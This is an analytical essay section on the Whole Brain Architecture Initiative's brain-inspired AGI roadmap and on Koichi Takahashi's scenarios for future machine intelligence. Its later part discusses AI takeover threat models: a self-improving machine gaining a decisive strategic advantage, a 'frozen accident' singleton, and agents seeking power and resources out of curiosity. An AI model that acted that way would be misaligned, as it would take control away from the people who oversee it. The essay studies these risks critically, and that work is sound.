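WBAI has made its most visible progress on anatomy. By the end of Takahashi's grant, the group had identified 38 brain regions with data good enough to yield reliable connections. Yamakawa has led a further grant, worth 74.36 million yen, since June 2022. It is due to end in March 2027, and Takahashi is not among its investigators. According to KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, the grant's official record, the team used large language models to extract anatomical data from papers. By its report for the 2023 fiscal year, the team had added data from about 250 papers to a database and was developing ways to check their credibility.

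That is still a small part of the literature. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa argued in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (2024) that WBAI could cover the whole brain only by automating the work, and they were still planning the technology to do so. WBAI does not appear to have published a complete BIF by late 2026.

The HCDs are further behind. WBAI and its collaborators have worked on the hippocampal formation, the amygdala, the basal ganglia, parts of the neocortex and the control of eye movements, among other regions and functions. The number of separate studies is growing, but nobody has shown that the diagrams fit together into a single account of the brain. The team planned to use language models to help design and check further diagrams. Yamakawa's *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (2022), which contains instructions for contributors,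 had gone through four revisions by October 2024.

There is no sign yet of software for the whole brain. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". To address this, they proposed BITS, a framework that turns Yamakawa's ideas about fidelity into a procedure for developers to follow from design to testing. For each uniform circuit, a developer can choose a detailed model with spiking neurons or a more abstract neural network that needs less computing power. The tests cover performance, resemblance to neural activity, agreement with the BRA and the effects of simulated damage.

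Taniguchi describes one of the more concrete results, a model his colleagues built that was inspired by the hippocampal formation. It combines a learned model of the world with a standard mapping method. They tested it on the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot without warning and it has to work out where it is. The model recovered the robot's position quickly and located it better than conventional models did. The result is useful engineering, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from copying the brain and how much from combining two good techniques.

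Yuji Ichisugi, one of the movement's three founders, has reached a similar point with a separate design for a brain-like AGI. He and his colleagues, including Naoto Takahashi but not Koichi Takahashi, report that they have tested the individual techniques and now expect to be able to integrate them. Both projects have working parts but no integrated system yet. The fourth milestone depends on such a system, so WBAI has not reached it either.

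WBAI has nevertheless remained active. It held its first international workshop online in July 2024, with four talks and a tutorial on making BRA data. A second followed in February 2025, and a third in November 2025 at ICONIP, an international conference on neural networks. WBAI also offers an annual award for research towards brain-inspired AGI. The prize for the 2025 round was 50,000 yen, according to Yamakawa's *Calling for Applications*. Earlier winners include Matthew Crosby and Benjamin Beyret, in 2020, for virtual environments that test animal intelligence. The workshops help to spread the data format, but at this scale WBAI depends heavily on work that other institutions pay for.

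### Whether copying the brain is quicker

Yamakawa subtitled his 2021 paper "Accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence by referring to the brain". He reasoned that developers would find a working design sooner if they searched only among brain-like ones. This is true only if they can describe the brain quickly enough and no other workable design is easier to find.

By 2026 the strongest general-purpose AI systems were large networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and their developers had not based the designs on brain anatomy. WBAI had not yet finished the anatomical description that is the first step in its roadmap, and was relying on large language models to help write it. The evidence so far is therefore strongly against the claim that copying the brain is the quicker route. It does not refute the central hypothesis, because a brain-like machine might still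 work if somebody finished one.

Japan's national "digital brain" programme set out to rebuild the brain in software from anatomical and physiological data. In slides presented to a government committee in August 2026, its project leader, Shigeo Okabe, reported that researchers can design models that help predict brain function without starting from such data. He also noted that the internal structure of many predictive models is becoming harder to access. A model built from an HCD has an advantage here because its developers have stated what each part is for.

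Supporters of brain-inspired AI can point to weaknesses in the large networks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, identifies three: current AI cannot interact properly with the physical world, learns in ways that leave it brittle, and uses too much energy and data. It recommends principles from neuroscience as remedies, such as designing a robot's body and controller together. These weaknesses are a good reason to borrow from the brain, but a much weaker reason to copy the architecture of the whole brain, because engineers can add one principle at a time to an existing network.

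Taniguchi proposes combining large pretrained models with brain-inspired modules in robots. He also asks how researchers could map a language model onto a BRA, but leaves open whether the two have a similar structure.

A better defence of WBAI's project is that a brain-like system would be useful even if another kind of general AI were built first. Yamakawa expects people to find such an AI familiar and easier to communicate with, and has argued that it would be easier to align. He also suggests that scientists could use it to study mental illness and cognitive impairment, and that it could even be a basis for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In March 2026, he and Tawatsuji published "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence" in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the 2021 subtitle,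 this title makes no claim about speed.

These uses put more weight on accuracy. An engineer can accept a wrong theory of the amygdala if the robot works, but a psychiatrist trying to understand fear needs a correct one. WBAI mainly uses human data for the neocortex, but because human data are incomplete, it often relies on data from other primates and rodents for other regions. Yamakawa calls the result "chimeric". Each entry may be correct for its source species, but the assembled diagram describes a brain that no animal has. The adequacy check would not necessarily catch this, since a paper on mice can support an entry in a model meant to resemble a human.

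Anatomical evidence is also often not enough to choose between rival HCDs. WBAI accepts contradictory diagrams into its database if each meets the criteria, to avoid excluding the right design too early. But this brings back some of the search the BRA was supposed to avoid. If ten regions had three acceptable diagrams each, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to combine them. Many would fail because the diagrams for neighbouring regions must give the same meaning to the signals those regions exchange. To choose among the rest, researchers would need to build the programs and compare them with neural recordings and the effects of brain damage.

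## Takahashi on future machine intelligence and alignment, 2018 to 2026

WBAI's roadmap ends with a working AGI. Takahashi has also written about what might happen after machines reach that level, beginning with a conference paper in Japanese in June 2018. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) describes four long-term outcomes and six constraints that would help decide between them. He wanted to find the points where the paths to these outcomes divide, not to predict which one the world would take, and he gave no dates or probabilities. An English translation followed in 2023.

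### Four scenarios and six constraints

- In the upper-bound scenario, machines designed by people, and any successors those machines design, stay below the human level and cannot act without instructions.
- In the ecosystem scenario, machines act on their own but stop improving before any one of them can dominate. They come to depend on one another, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.
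- In the multipolar scenario, one machine could in principle come to dominate, but treaties or rival machines prevent it, at least for a time.
- In the singleton scenario, one machine improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi made the term more specific by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

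| Constraint | What it limits | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether a machine can handle unforeseen situations without instructions | Between the upper bound and the other scenarios |
| Improving its own structure | Whether a machine can design a better one that uses the same computing power | Between the upper bound and the other scenarios |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy allows | Before a singleton becomes possible |
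| Physical infrastructure | How fast a machine can develop better hardware | Before a singleton becomes possible |
| Relative advantage | How far a lead over other machines leads to dominance | Before a singleton becomes possible |
| Locality | How fast a machine spread over a large area can respond | Before a singleton becomes possible |

Engineers could get past the upper bound either by designing a human-level machine directly or, if that fails, by building a simpler machine that improves its own structure. Takahashi measured autonomy by how long a machine can act without human directions, and expected companies to pursue it as long as the cost was reasonable. By 2026 AI agents were completing long tasks in software and research without supervision, so the upper-bound scenario now looks the least likely of the four.

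None of the six constraints separates the multipolar scenario from the singleton. Takahashi suggested that the branch between them may depend on whether designers can limit a machine's tendency to acquire resources. Alignment research therefore bears more directly on this branch than on the others.

### The physical limits

Takahashi estimated whether physics allows an ordinary device to match the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at 300 K, about room temperature, costs at least

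k_B T ln 2 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Physicists call this the Landauer limit. On Takahashi's more realistic assumption, an operation on numbers with N bits of precision loses about N log N bits. For N = 10 that is about 33 bits, so the operation costs at least 33 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Takahashi gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is ten times too high.

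The error doesn't affect his conclusion. He assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. This is 10,000 times the corrected minimum and 1,000 times the one he gives, so an efficient machine with the brain's computing power would be well within physical limits. His figure for the brain's speed is a rough guess. In 2015 Takahashi and colleagues had used 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would make the margin ten times wider.

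He also concluded that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. This was true of hardware at the time, which used thousands of times the Landauer limit for each switching operation. The limit itself is much less restrictive. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, one megawatt could power 10²⁵ operations per second, equivalent to as many as a billion brains by Takahashi's figures. Reversible computers, which do not erase information, could in principle avoid even this limit.

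Better hardware takes time to develop because new physical effects have to be tested by experiment, and an experiment cannot run faster than the process under study. Simulation often doesn't help, because simulating unknown material properties requires a finer level of detail and is usually slower than the real process. Takahashi knows this problem from his own laboratory work, where he helped develop a robot that searched on its own for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. Such a robot can work day and night, but it cannot make the cells grow faster.

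The speed of light limits how quickly a machine can respond if its parts are far apart. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so a round trip takes at least 133. Takahashi puts the response time of the human brain at about 100 milliseconds. A planet-sized machine that needed signals from all its parts before responding would therefore react no faster than a person.

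A machine could place copies of itself around the world to respond locally, but then the copies would have to agree. Takahashi cites two results from computer science. The first is that when the network between the copies fails, they must either stop answering or risk giving inconsistent answers. The second is that a single failed copy can prevent the others from reaching agreement within any guaranteed time. In practice, engineers handle both problems by waiting for the system to recover, but a machine competing on speed would fall behind if it waited.

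### Why a small lead may not last

Takahashi then considered several machines with similar physical resources and incomplete information about one another. Each benefits from predicting what the others will do. To stay ahead, a machine must predict further into the future than its rival's reaction time and the time messages take to travel between them.

The computation needed for prediction can grow rapidly with the number of steps. If there are ten possible moves at each step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times the computation. A machine with 1,000 times its rival's computing power could then look only three steps further ahead, and one with the power of a billion brains only nine steps further than a single brain. Takahashi concluded that a machine would need to lead by orders of magnitude to be sure of defeating every attack.

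This reasoning is sound for problems where the computation needed grows exponentially with size, but Takahashi extends it to problems where it grows more slowly. If the computation needed grows with the cube of a problem's size, 1,000 times the computing power is enough for a problem ten times as large, which could be a substantial advantage. He also assumes that new technology spreads at a constant rate and that imbalances of power eventually even out. Someone who expects a leading developer to keep its methods secret would have little reason to accept either assumption.

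Takahashi allows for one exception. A machine might gain extra resources by chance and use them to improve its technology, or to seize more resources, before the others catch up. If it can consolidate its position faster than its rivals can recover, its temporary lead could become permanent and produce a singleton. He calls this outcome a "frozen accident".

### Curiosity as a reason to seek power

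In the 2018 paper Takahashi expected autonomous machines to seek computing power and access to sensors, because both improve prediction, which helps with almost any goal. He returned to this tendency in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), written with Yusuke Hayashi, a fellow director of ALIGN. Earlier work by Alexander Turner and others had treated power as a means to later reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that a machine may also seek power out of curiosity.

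Hayashi and Takahashi start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, replaces exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour. They connect Self-AIXI to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next.

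A robot in a room with four doors that lead to four different rooms can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four doors led to the same corridor, its choice would not change the outcome, and its empowerment would be zero.

In simplified notation, their main equation is

E = I − D.

Here, I is the agent's true empowerment, D measures how far its behaviour is from the best possible, and E is an approximation called variational empowerment. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and E rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a perfect learner also maximises empowerment.

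But E can rise without the agent gaining any control, because learning closes the gap D without necessarily changing I. The robot whose doors all lead to one corridor could learn to behave perfectly and still have no influence over where it ends up. To seek power, the agent must also prefer situations in which I is large. Hayashi and Takahashi support this with an example of two regions that offer the same immediate reward. An agent that cares only about the reward might be indifferent between them, but one that values empowerment would choose the region with more possible actions. The example shows only how such an agent would behave if someone built it, so it doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power.

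The 2025 paper warns that the problem could arise even with an AI scientist that pursues truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity". Takahashi is working towards machines of roughly this kind, and directs a project in RIKEN's programme on AI for science. In an interview on RIKEN's *What if an AI won a Nobel Prize?*, he compares AI to the steam engine, which automated physical labour. He thinks AI may come to automate intellectual labour, including the creative work of forming new hypotheses, but insists that it "does not take anything away from science". The interview is about the benefits for research and the paper is about the risks of very capable agents, so the two don't conflict, but both the benefits and the risks come from the same ability to investigate independently.

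### What brain-like design would change

In 2018 Takahashi argued that physics does not forbid human-level AI, provided that a system computationally identical to the brain's neural connections would have the same cognitive abilities. The argument gives only limited support to WBAI's approach, because the brain reference architecture describes groups of neurons and leaves out most of the detail that a computationally identical copy would need.

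He also discussed modularity, this time as an aid to machines that redesign themselves. Suppose a machine has ten modules, with 100 possible designs for each. Searching every combination would mean considering 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ designs, but if the machine could improve each module separately, it would need to test only 10 × 100 = 1,000. This works only if the modules interact weakly, a property Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. Takahashi wrote that nobody had tested whether a human-level machine could have this property, or whether the human brain has it. BriCA's developers had already seen that modules which learn together can disrupt one another, which is a reason for doubt.

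If brain-like machines turned out to be nearly decomposable, engineers could study or repair them one part at a time, but a self-improving machine could do the same to itself. This safety trade-off follows from Takahashi's argument, though he does not discuss it in the 2018 paper. Developers who rely on modularity for safety would therefore also need to control who or what can change the modules.

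### Whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to align

Takahashi does not appear to have argued in public that a brain-like AGI would be safer than another kind. Yamakawa made that case for WBAI in the Future of Life Institute's April 2017 interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought it would be easier to give human behaviour and values to an AI whose design followed the brain, and to communicate with it even if superintelligence soon surpassed people. He also thought such an AI could serve as a bridge between people and a superintelligence with a less familiar design.

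Human-like thinking doesn't guarantee good aims, since people with normal brains commit fraud and start wars. Copying the brain's anatomy also doesn't determine what a machine will value. In the reinforcement-learning account of the basal ganglia, the system learns from a reward signal, so a developer who copied the circuit perfectly would still have to choose what to reward. People also acquire many of their values from their families and societies, which a wiring diagram leaves out. A human-like AI intended as a bridge to a superintelligence might understand the superintelligence no better than people do.

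A more practical advantage is that developers would know what each part is for. Yamakawa argued that the abilities of a general intelligence arise from many connected features produced by learning, which people cannot separate by hand. The whole brain architecture divides the system into functional parts that developers can still separate. If a robot started avoiding a room, for example, they could check whether the component that estimates the value of each situation had lowered its estimate for that room.

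But they would still have to find out why. A component's place in the diagram doesn't show what it has learned, just as two people with the same brain regions can hold different beliefs. Its label might also be wrong, because a learning component can start to do something its designers did not intend. Yamakawa's tests of biological plausibility could catch some of these changes, but they measure resemblance to the brain, and a component could closely resemble the brain and still have learned something dangerous.

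Yamakawa himself says that neurons in most of the brain mix many kinds of information, so a close copy of the brain could be hard to read neuron by neuron, even with a plan of its parts. WBAI would still have the advantage of writing that plan in advance, whereas researchers who study a language model have to work out its organisation after training.

WBAI's other safety argument is about who controls the technology. In 2017 its stated vision was a world in which AI "exists in harmony with humanity", and its mission was to promote the open development of the whole brain architecture. Open development lets outsiders inspect the design and makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise the technology.

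In the same interview, Yamakawa gave a strong argument against openness. He compared a large field of people carrying bamboo spears with a small room in which everyone has a bomb. He said ten people in the room could watch and trust one another, but nobody could rely on ten billion. He also expected periods when the power to destroy humanity would exceed the power to defend it. If a finished AGI gave its users that destructive power, giving it to everyone would create the situation he feared. What WBAI has published so far carries much less risk, since an anatomical database is far from a working AGI. WBAI could stay open about the brain data and restrict the finished system, but it would be giving up part of its mission.

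Yamakawa hoped for an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", in which enhanced humans and public AIs live together. No person would fully understand it, but people would control its basic direction. In this optimistic version of Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, people would still face the difficulty of steering a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

### ALIGN and the alignment of whole societies

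Takahashi's main work on alignment has been through ALIGN, which he chairs. He and his colleagues established it in 2023, according to his abstract for a public forum in Yokohama on 30 June 2024, on OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024). AI Safety Tokyo, a local study group, also described it as founded in the wake of a conference on alignment held in Japan in March 2023. Takahashi's slides for the forum give the founding date as September 2024, which cannot be right because the forum took place before then. The year is probably wrong, though the month may be correct.

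In the slides, Takahashi described the usual aim of alignment as making today's AI follow the intentions of its developers and users without causing harm. He considered this too narrow because AI is changing and does not operate in isolation. He divided the field by whether researchers study single models or whole societies, and by whether they study current or future AI.

| | Current AI | Future AI |
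|---|---|---|
| Single models | Make AI follow the intentions and values of its developers and users | Control more capable and autonomous AI and align it with human values |
| Whole societies | Create a harmonious society of people and AI | Create a harmonious society of people, AI and AGI |

Methods for single models include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Takahashi listed the social sciences for whole societies and, with a question mark, mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good joint outcome. At the same forum, Satoshi Kurihara, the president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, mentioned flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes. Each trading program may do what its owner wants and still contribute to the crash.

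The division fits Takahashi's 2018 scenarios. With a singleton, the outcome would depend on whether one machine was aligned, whereas in an ecosystem people could align each machine separately and still get a bad result. But "harmonious" is a vague goal, and researchers need a way to measure progress toward it. One ALIGN project looked for conditions under which a system of humans, AI and superintelligence would remain stable. Stability is easier to define than harmony, but a stable society can still be oppressive.

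Takahashi also wanted more people in Japan to work on these problems. He had served as an expert on the government's draft guidelines for AI research in 2017. He thought Japanese discussion had focused on immediate risks such as bias and privacy. In 2024 he set ALIGN the goal of making alignment a normal part of public debate, research and policy in Japan within eighteen months. ALIGN organised webinars and study groups, and prepared what he described as the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. The community had about 100 active members at the time of his talk, and a year later Hayashi put its membership at more than 290.

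The wider goal has been harder to reach. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, reports in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that politicians and the public have still hardly heard of the most serious risks from AI. He was asking for money, so he had an interest in stressing the need. He also counted about 80 AI safety events in Japan in the previous year, but found that volunteers run most of the groups and that many have to turn down promising work for lack of time.

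Yamakawa has since led part of ALIGN in his own direction. In June 2025 he published a manifesto in his own name, calling for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. In *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”*, Yamakawa (2026) announced that he would chair a new section of ALIGN to pursue this idea. He argues that people are losing the ability to control AI as a mere tool and should prepare to live alongside it. Takahashi's 2024 plan also aimed at a shared society, but it treated control of advanced AI as a separate task.
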